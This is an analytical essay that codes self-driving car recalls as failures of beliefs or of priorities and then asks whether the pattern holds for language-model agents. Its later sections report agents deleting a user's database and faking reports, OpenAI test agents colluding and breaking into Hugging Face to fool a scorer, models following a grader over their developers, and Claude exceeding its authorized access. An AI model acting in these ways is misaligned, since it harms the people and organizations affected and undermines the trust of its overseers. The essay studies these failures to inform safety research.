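Each case gets one of five codes, based on the substitution test:

- Beliefs: correct beliefs alone would have prevented the harm, and correct priorities alone would not. This code also covers failures to find or carry out the best action.
- Priorities: correct priorities alone would have prevented the harm, and correct beliefs alone would not.
- Either repair: each would have been enough by itself.
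- Neither alone: the harm would have persisted unless both were corrected.
- Unclear: the published account fits more than one code, or the recall covers several defects of different kinds.

If nobody crashed, the dangerous behaviour counts as the harm. Traffic law and ordinary road safety set the standard for correct priorities. Dates are those of the recall filing, except for Tempe, where the date is that of the crash.

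| Date | System | Stated cause | Code | Worst injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2018 | Uber | Operator not watching; software never forecast that the pedestrian would cross | Beliefs | Death |
| Mar 2022 | Pony.ai | False alarm shut the system down | Beliefs | None |
| Aug 2022 | Cruise | Wrong forecast of an oncoming car during a left turn | Beliefs | Not stated |
| Apr 2023 | Cruise | Wrong forecast of an articulated bus | Beliefs | None |
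| Nov 2023 | Cruise | Frontal collision classified as a side one, so the car pulled over | Either repair | Serious |
| Feb 2024 | Waymo | Wrong forecast of a towed pickup | Beliefs | None |
| Jun 2024 | Waymo | Low damage score for a pole; no hard edge on the map | Unclear | None |
| Aug 2024 | Cruise | Needless braking, with three possible causes | Unclear | Not stated |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox | Needless hard braking in two situations | Unclear | Minor |
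| May 2025 | Zoox | Overconfident forecast of a car leaving a driveway | Beliefs | None |
| May 2025 | Waymo | Detection of gates and chains, or the response to them | Unclear | None |
| May 2025 | Zoox | Lost track of a person lying beside the car | Beliefs | Minor |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | Moved out of other vehicles' way instead of waiting for a school bus | Either repair | None |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox | Needless lane crossings, with several causes | Unclear | None |
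| May 2026 | Waymo | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | Unclear | None |
| Jul 2026 | Waymo | Wrong priorities "and/or" unrecognized construction zones | Unclear | Not stated |
| Jul 2026 | Zoox | Did not detect heavy smoke at a fire | Beliefs | None |
| Aug 2026 | Avride | "Inaccurate" sideways manoeuvres made with high confidence | Unclear | Not stated |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | Entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear | None |
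| Nov 2026 | Waymo | Did not stay stopped for manual traffic control | Unclear | Not stated |

Eight cases are coded as beliefs, two as either repair and ten as unclear. None is a clear case of wrong priorities alone.

Four Level 2 cases described earlier are counted separately. The Mountain View crash is a beliefs case. Williston is neither a beliefs case nor a priorities case alone, because Autopilot's sensors could not reliably detect crossing traffic, and the same is probably true of Delray Beach. Tesla's rolling stops are the only clear priorities case in either group. These four are examples, not a full set, so they can't give a meaningful share for each type.

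### How the less familiar cases fit

Cruise recalled 80 driving systems in August 2022 after one of its cars stopped in the middle of a left turn. An oncoming car was going about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on crash. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

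Cruise wrote that its software "had to decide between two different risk scenarios" and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. That choice depended on the software's forecast that the oncoming car would turn, even though it sounds like a question of values. On a tight street corner, with a radius of about 10 metres, a car's tyres lose grip at roughly 20 mph. At 40 mph, the oncoming car would have had to brake hard before turning, so a well-built system should have assigned a lower probability to the turn. If nobody could have made a better forecast, the crash was bad luck, but Cruise said its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

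Zoox had a similar problem in Las Vegas in April 2025. A car crept out of a driveway and stopped, and an empty robotaxi collided with it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi had based its path on that prediction and could not respond in time. The problem occurred only above 40 mph, so Zoox resumed driverless service on slower roads while it worked on a fix.

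The next month, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. The software could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to a car that was stationary or barely moving. This case resembles the Cruise dragging but is coded differently because Cruise's software had registered a collision and drove off anyway. Zoox didn't report whether its software had registered the impact. If it had, a rule to wait for remote staff would also have kept the car still, and the case would count as either repair.

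The smoke case is simpler. In June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not yet coned off by firefighters. It braked hard, stopped and reversed out with remote guidance. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke. If the car didn't detect the smoke, it couldn't give it the right priority.

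Needless braking is harder to classify as a failure of values or competence. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) followed three crashes in which another road user hit a braking Cruise car from behind. The company listed three possible causes. Two were competence failures, in which the software wrongly predicted what the road user behind would do or sensed less precisely at close range. The third was that the software "erroneously responds to a perceived risk ahead", which could describe either a false alarm or too little weight given to the safety of the road user behind.

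Zoox's braking recall covers two crashes from April 2024, each involving a motorcycle. In San Francisco, Zoox wrote, the software wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle approaching quickly from behind. In Las Vegas, it braked too hard for a nearby cyclist. According to Claims Journal (2025), Zoox said its software may have "reacted overcautiously" to cyclists near a crosswalk when the light had just turned green. Overcautious driving, like impatient driving, can result from wrong priorities if the car creates one danger by doing too much to avoid another.

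Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes cars with a human operator aboard veering or merging towards vehicles in the next lane without yielding or leaving enough room. The updated software doesn't change lanes when it identifies a potential conflict. The old software may have missed such conflicts, which would be a perception failure, or identified them and gone ahead, which would be a value failure.

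### Between 10 and 60 percent

The most useful number is the share of cases in which correct priorities alone would have prevented the harm, including the two cases coded as either repair. That share ranges from 2 in 20, if all ten unclear cases were competence failures, to 12 in 20, if all ten were value failures.

Even if these codes were certain, 20 cases could differ by chance from the longer-run pattern. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of underlying shares that are reasonably compatible with the count. The simplest formula works badly for small samples. For 2 in 20, it gives a range from −3 to 23 percent, and a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

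(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p̂ = 0.1 and n = 20, the interval is centred on 16.4 percent and extends 13.7 percentage points either side.

| Unclear cases treated as | Value failures | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence failures | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
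| Value failures | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |

So the underlying share of failures caused by wrong priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 78 percent. That range casts doubt on the claims that wrong priorities never matter and that they explain nearly everything, but it is too wide to show whether they are a minor cause or the main one. The minimum for competence failures is firmer, because correct beliefs alone would have been enough to prevent the failure in at least 10 of the 20 cases, however the unclear ones are classified.

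The best guess is that about a third of the 20 cases are value failures. The descriptions of the pole and gate collisions suggest competence failures, and the description of the flooded road suggests a value failure. The other seven unclear cases could be either, and splitting them evenly gives 4.5 value failures among the unclear cases. Adding the two either-repair cases makes 6.5 in 20, or 33 percent. This is a judgement about vague wording, and another reader could reasonably reach 20 or 45 percent.

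Better information about the existing cases would help more than additional cases. If the true share were 10 percent, estimating it to within 5 points would take about 140 cases. Companies filed six of these recalls in 2026, and at that rate reaching 140 would take about 20 more years. Waymo, Zoox, Cruise's owner and Avride could close the 50-point gap between the two counts by publishing what their software had estimated in ten sets of incidents.

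The Wilson interval also assumes the cases are independent, and some probably aren't. Waymo told NHTSA in July 2026 that its update improved how the cars recognized freeway construction zones and gave those zones higher priority than other freeway hazards. Its cars then entered closed lanes 11 more times in October and November. If the November recall covers the same defect as the July one, the table counts that defect twice.

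### Counting only the cases with injuries

Four cases involved a known injury: Tempe, the Cruise dragging, the Zoox braking crashes and the fallen scooter rider. The two motorcyclists in the Zoox crashes had minor injuries, according to RideApart's *Amazon-Owned Zoox Self-Driving Vehicles Involved in Two Motorcycle Crashes*. The value share is 1 in 4 if the Zoox braking was a competence failure and 2 in 4 if it was a value failure. The Wilson intervals are 5 to 70 percent and 15 to 85 percent. They are too wide to show that the value share in injury cases differs from the share in all 20 cases.

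The range is sensitive to small changes in what counts as an injury case. The scooter rider was hurt before the Zoox software made its mistake, and without that case the range is 1 in 3 to 2 in 3. Another five filings don't state whether anyone was hurt. If the scooter case is included and somebody was hurt in all five, the range becomes 1 in 9 to 6 in 9, or 11 to 67 percent, which is close to the result for the full set.

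Tempe's code also depends on whether the harm is the collision or the death. The table codes Tempe as beliefs because correct priorities would not have prevented the collision. But they could have slowed the impact, and Elaine Herzberg might then have survived. In that case, correcting either the priorities or the beliefs would have prevented her death, and both of the most serious cases would involve wrong priorities as well as wrong beliefs.

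### Has the share risen since 2022?

Wrong priorities should cause a growing share of failures as perception improves, even if the priorities get no worse. Suppose a fleet has 70 competence failures and 30 failures from wrong priorities per billion miles. If better sensors and forecasts halve the competence failures, wrong priorities cause 30 of the remaining 65 failures, and their share rises from 30 to 46 percent.

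The recalls from 2022 onwards can be split into two periods. Tempe is left out because it happened four years before the first of these recalls.

| Period | Recalls | Beliefs | Either repair | Unclear | Value share, lower count | Value share, upper count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14% | 43% |
| 2025–2026 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 8% | 75% |

The value share falls slightly if the unclear cases are competence failures and rises from 43 to 75 percent if they are value failures. Even that rise is weak evidence of a trend. By Fisher's exact test, which works for small samples, chance would produce a difference at least this unusual about one time in three if the share hadn't changed.

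More extreme assumptions about the unclear cases give opposite trends. If the early ones were competence failures and the later ones value failures, the share of value failures rose from 14 to 75 percent, a difference that chance would produce only about one time in 50. If the early ones were value failures and the later ones competence failures, the share fell from 43 to 8 percent. The recalls therefore can't show whether the share of value failures has risen.

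The recalls do show a rise in unclear cases, from two of the seven early ones to eight of the 12 later ones. The companies may have fixed many of the simple misperceptions and now face failures with several causes. Waymo's two explicit references to wrong priorities fit that explanation, since they date from December 2025 (the school bus filing) and July 2026 (the construction zone filing). Another possible explanation is that the mix of companies writing the filings changed. Cruise filed four of the early recalls and none of the later ones, while all five of Zoox's were later. Waymo's cars had also started driving on freeways without a human driver, and two of its six later recalls arose there.

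### What the recalls leave out

The companies write their own filings, which probably hides some value failures. A wrong forecast sounds like a technical error, while a wrong priority sounds like a decision somebody should have made differently, so a company has more reason to be vague about a wrong priority.

Companies also file some recalls reluctantly. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) records that NHTSA told the company its software had a safety defect and asked it to file. Cruise filed its 2022 recall "in deference to the agency's position" and its 2024 recall at NHTSA's request, to close an investigation. Zoox argued for months that its braking problems were not defects. Waymo's November 2026 recalls came days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).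 A company that doesn't accept that there is a defect has little reason to explain the priorities behind it.

A recall can also end an investigation without answering its questions about a car's priorities. NHTSA investigated Cruise's caution around pedestrians but closed the investigation with a recall about how the cars behaved after a collision, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). It investigated Zoox's cars for both sudden braking and their behavior around people in crosswalks, then closed that investigation with the braking recall. The agency may have found nothing wrong with the cars' caution in either case, but the recalls don't show whether it did.

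A deliberate tradeoff is even less likely to appear in these records. Waymo would file a recall over its cars' assertiveness only if it or NHTSA decided that the resulting behavior was a safety defect. If the company is content with the priorities it gave its cars and nobody complains, there is no filing.

Other gaps probably cause competence failures to be undercounted. All 19 recalls were for problems the companies could address with new software, new maps or limits on where the cars drive. If a camera can't pick out a dark object at night, a software update may not help, and the company may treat this as a known limit of the sensor instead of a defect. A car that narrowly misses a cyclist it never detected may also log nothing unusual, whereas a car that detects the cyclist and passes too close leaves a record. One-off misperceptions are also easier to dismiss as too rare to need a recall.

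The recalls and investigations differ in how many events they cover. Most of the beliefs cases involved a single event, but one unclear recall covers 62 lane crossings by Zoox cars and another covers 16 collisions with gates and chains. The accounts of all 20 cases mention about 154 events, only nine of them in cases coded as beliefs. Counted by event, the value share ranges from 9 to 94 percent. The lower figure is close to the one from counting cases, but at the upper figure competence failures would account for almost none of the events. The count is rough, because Avride's 21 incidents may not all involve the same defect and Waymo's school bus filing covers only some of its violations. Events from the same defect also aren't independent, so a Wilson interval for the 154 would be far too narrow.

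The estimate leaves out crashes that nobody investigated, and it is hard to tell which way they would move it. In many of them, another driver hit a stationary automated car, so they would add nothing. The rest could include more misperceptions that companies fixed in routine updates, and more cases like the Santa Monica crash, where the main question is the car's choice of speed. The recalls probably understate the share of wrong priorities, because companies rarely recall a car for behaving as they intended, but the recalls don't show by how much.

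## Whether the pattern holds for language-model agents

Wrong priorities may account for about a third of the recorded failures of driving software, but language-model agents differ from driving software in ways that could raise or lower that share. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses to run a command, edit a file or open a web page. It then reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes repeating this cycle for days.

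Engineers can write a car's priorities into a cost function, but a language-model agent gets its goal in ordinary words, and people leave a lot out. A user who writes "make the failing tests pass" doesn't usually add "without deleting them". If the agent deletes the tests, it may have misunderstood the request, or understood it and put a passing result ahead of working code.

An agent's tendency to do one or the other comes largely from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes down how much a passing test should count against an honest answer, so engineers can't look up that weighting after a failure. End-to-end driving models have the same problem, but a car chooses among a few kinds of manoeuvre, while an agent can write new software to reach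 its goal. Agents also have no traffic code to settle whose priorities count as correct, and the nearest substitute is the instructions of the user and the developer.

No agency routinely investigates AI agents' failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes, so the public mostly hears about them from victims and the companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, wants companies to log these incidents and examine the "motives" behind the worst of them, according to The Decoder. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators an advantage.

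### Cummings's warning from the road

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that the failures of self-driving cars show how other AI will fail. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023), she wrote that cars and language models work on the same principles, because both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input. In a set of slides, *Deploying AI*, she offers the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

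She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. The resulting failures are hard to predict. A car can behave differently on the same street as the sun moves, and a language model can give a different answer when a user reorders the words of a question. Companies have to keep updating both as the world changes. Failures can also spread, as when 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre and caused a traffic jam. Her most contestable lesson is that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement, because these systems can't assess whether their estimates are good enough to act on.

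Cummings's examples include the Pony.ai shutdown, the Cruise left turn and the Cruise bus crash, all of which were competence failures. If language-model agents resemble self-driving cars in this respect, most of their failures should also be competence failures.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but in the later IIHS study Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile than human-driven cars. Her claim about judgement is also too strong for current agents. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent considered an experiment that might have helped it cheat on a test. It estimated a less than 5 percent chance that the experiment would matter and perhaps more than a 20 percent risk to its own task, and dropped the idea.

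That agent handled uncertainty reasonably well, and the problem was what it was trying to do. Cummings is probably right that agents will have hidden errors and disrupt the systems around them. But her comparison gives readers little reason to expect an agent that understands its instructions and works around them.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They run the same model on the same task many times and split its error with a standard formula from statistics:

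Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For multiple-choice questions, they use a version built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

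Bias² = D(y ‖ f̄)

Variance = the average over runs of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the options in one run, and f̄ is the average of those probabilities over all runs, calculated from their logarithms.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and describing how the model would act in situations that matter for safety, such as being disconnected.

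In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer runs were clearly more incoherent than shorter runs on the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

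Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion doesn't necessarily fit the driving record, because bias and variance don't correspond to wrong values and incompetence. For example, the two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup because of a wrong forecast, but their error counts as bias because it was consistent.

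The reverse can happen too. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a share p of its runs, and each harmful run scores 1 while the others score 0. With squared error, which the researchers use for the software repairs, the total error is p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). Variance therefore makes up a share 1 − p of the error, whatever the cause of the harm.

| Runs with the harm | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share of the error |
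|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

An agent that knowingly deletes a user's files in one run out of ten would score as 90 percent incoherent, even though wrong values caused the deletions.

The choice of tasks also limits what the study can show. The researchers divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second was negligible in their tasks, which mostly had clear right answers, but they worry that it would dominate in capable models whose objectives are badly specified. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often training instils the wrong priorities. The models also date from 2025, and today's agents work for much longer. That could make their errors more incoherent, or better self-correction could make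 them less so.

Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging helps with exam questions, but an agent can't repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, and average the results.

### Counting agents' failures

The best-known count of agの failures by type is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several language-model agents work together, and sorts their failures into 14 types in three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of more than 200 runs attributed 42 percent of failures to how people had specified the system, 37 percent to "inter-agent misalignment" and 21 percent to poor checking of the result. A larger dataset has 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks, which a language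 model labelled, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Those labels call for some caution, since the model that sorted crash reports for Silva and colleagues often named the wrong subsystem.

"Misalignment" here means that agents failed to coordinate, for example because one ignored another's input or didn't ask about an ambiguous request. It has little to do with wrong values.

A few of the 14 types could include value failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, gives rates of 11.8 percent for disobeying the task's instructions, 7.4 percent for drifting away from the task, 1.5 percent for stepping outside an assigned role and 0.8 percent for withholding information from another agent. These add up to 21.5 percent, but some or all of these cases may not be value failures. Other types could also include value failures. For example, stopping before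 the task is finished (6.2 percent) might reflect a mistake about what remained to be done or a preference for finishing quickly.

The labels describe symptoms, as "planning" does in the disengagement reports. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of agents, links drifting off task both to hallucination, in which a model makes something up, and to attacks that feed the agent malicious instructions. An agent that drifted off task because it had the wrong priorities would get the same label.

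Newer schemes don't fill the gap. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a 2026 taxonomy by Greyling that sorts failures by which layer of the software around the model needs repair. The paper also cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in commercial use, but these are failures such as endless loops and exhausted budgets, so they can't show how common other causes are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, which excludes any run where an agent reached the right answer by cheating.

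The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, includes more serious harm, but only in cases that somebody publicized. Its title for the Replit case describes unauthorized, destructive commands but doesn't give a cause. None of these sources lets us calculate a share of value failures to compare with the 10 to 60 percent from the driving cases.

The MAST researchers argue, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better language models alone won't fix all the failures, because a badly organized group can fail even if its members are capable. This is close to the systems-safety view of the Cruise crash.

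### The deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to change nothing without permission, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's service, which lets people create software by describing it. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

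According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. He had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes.

Correct beliefs alone would probably have prevented the deletion, because an agent that recognized that the database held live records would have had no apparent reason to destroy them. Correct priorities would probably have been enough too, since an agent that put Lemkin's instruction first would have stopped and asked about the empty results. The case therefore belongs under "either repair", with the school bus recall.

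That code depends on the agent still having the instruction available. Lemkin had been working with it for more than 100 hours, and language models can lose track of earlier text in long sessions. If the agent had lost the instruction, this was purely a competence failure. The agent later admitted to having "violated your explicit trust and instructions", but its messages don't settle the matter, because a language model can write a suitable apology without any reliable record of why it acted.

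The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but the restore function worked. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". This suggests the agent mistakenly believed the database couldn't be restored. Missing documents don't explain well Lemkin's other complaint in The Register, that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. It may have prioritized making the software appear to work over reporting the bugs honestly.

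Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. That would have saved Lemkin's data whatever the agent's beliefs and priorities were, so we can't tell from the fix whether its beliefs or its priorities were at fault. The same is true of Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

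Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But the agents believed that the scoring software would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it, which led to the break-in. METR's software tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

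The belief about the scorer was false, because OpenAI ran no such check. An agent that knew this could have submitted its answer and would have had little reason to attack anybody. Even so, the break-in was a value failure rather than a case of "either repair" under the substitution test, which considers what a well-built system would have believed with the same information. The agents had inferred the check from a research paper about the test they were taking, which seems reasonable. A well-built system might have made the same inference, found its task impossible and reported that. The break-in was also a far more harmful value failure than Tesla's rolling stops. Even agents with perfect information about the scorer would probably have cheated on the test they were taking.

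The agents' written reasoning supports this. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then continued, because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. One agent refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the others did. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

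This is much better evidence of priorities than any recall filing, but the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and had no time to check the motive tags in detail. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The break-in also shows that the bias and variance measure depends heavily on which runs it includes. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. By the formula above, variance makes up less than 10 percent of that failure. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them, and variance makes up 96.5 percent of the failure. Neither figure is quite valid, because the agents had different tasks and influenced one another.

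OpenAI's own choices contributed. It used a test with impossible tasks, its isolation failed, and it didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. Publicly available agents may therefore be less prone to this behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

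### Models that side with the grader

One possible cause is that training taught the agents to pursue a high score for its own sake. This is hard to detect because a model that pursues a high score behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The same problem arose with the two cars that braked at the same moments for different reasons.

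In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whose wishes a model follows by changing what it believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and not how AI models behave, so any difference in the copies' behaviour comes from their beliefs about those wishes, not from imitating behaviour they had read about.

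The researchers checked the method on models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

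| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader far more closely, even when it acknowledged in its written reasoning the conflict with its developers. There was a similar upward trend, on average, when the conflict was over trivial points of programming style, though its strength varied between tests. Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

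This is a value failure by the developers' standard. If the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, a model with accurate beliefs will break its promise. The later version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but it might stop doing so if it learned otherwise or decided that nobody was grading it.

Driving data could not have revealed that a model seeks its grader's approval, because crash reports and recalls begin with bad behaviour, and such a model can behave perfectly until the grader and the developers want different things. Investigators also can't rerun a crash after giving the car the opposite belief about what its training rewarded, and a planner with hand-written weights has no such belief.

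The result also doesn't conflict with the work of Hägele and colleagues, who mostly chose tasks in which the grader rewards what the developers want. A model could fail incoherently on hard science questions and still consistently do what its grader rewards when the developers want something else.

Højmark and colleagues tested mainly programming tasks, and they warn that a model may seek reward in one setting but not in another. Models sometimes identified such a setup as a test and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators wanted. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The researchers doubt that standard alignment training would reliably remove the tendency, because a model that predicts its grader well can score as highly as one that shares its developers' aims.

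## Where alignment effort should go

If most of the harm that AI systems do comes from incompetence, it may seem obvious that safety researchers should work mainly on incompetence. The argument has three premises:

- Most of the recorded harm came from systems that misread a situation or acted clumsily.
- Future harm, including harm by language-model agents, will resemble the recorded harm.
- Researchers should divide their effort between kinds of failure according to how much harm each one causes.

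If all three are true, alignment work on deployed agents should turn from goals and values to perception, uncertainty and reliability.

### The case for working on reliability

Raji and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many deployed AI systems fail at the tasks they are sold to do, and that these failures cause harm before any question about values comes up. Debates about AI ethics tend to assume that the systems work and ask whether they serve good ends. Raji and colleagues found that researchers acknowledged these failures but had done little to study them systematically. They also cite a study by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers often define AI by how human-like it is, and who worried that this could draw attention away from more practical problems.

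In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread and gave people time to find and fix faults. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. If they are right, the record of ordinary AI accidents is a good guide to future failures.

Both also worked on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), which tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and scored them separately for accuracy and reliability. One reliability measure is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Other measures cover whether rewording a request changes the result, and whether an agent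 that reports 80 percent confidence is right 80 percent of the time. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability.

Reliability work also has a practical advantage because engineers can check a system's forecasts against events more easily than they can check its priorities. Customers want reliability, too. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

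### How much recorded harm came from incompetence

The driving record partly supports the claim about past harm. Correct beliefs alone would have prevented at least half of the failures in the recalls and investigations, but wrong priorities could account for 10 to 60 percent of them. Nobody has a usable figure for language-model agents, and even their well-documented incidents are hard to classify.

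Anthropic has struggled to classify some failures of its Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic called the incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress, and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

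In effect, the letter says that Claude had a false belief and acted reasonably on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers a separate incident in British testing, instead blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Motivated reasoning is hard to classify with the substitution test because it produces a false belief from a priority. Suppose an agent finds evidence that a system is real but, because it wants to finish its task, decides that the system must be simulated. Correct beliefs alone would have stopped the agent, and so would correct priorities, since it would then have had no reason to explain the evidence away. The agent already had the evidence it needed, but an analyst who looked only at its final belief would call this a misperception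 and recommend better perception.

The British incident is harder to blame on a false belief. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had misconfigured the test, though the model may still have misjudged what it was allowed to do.

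Failures described as unreliability can also come from wrong priorities. Rabanser and colleagues list Replit's deletion of a customer's database as an example of unreliability, but an agent that put the customer's instructions first would probably not have deleted it. Their study explicitly excludes value alignment. An agent that cheated on every attempt would get a perfect score for consistency, because success rates of 0 and 1 both score 1.

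### When limited ability keeps harm low

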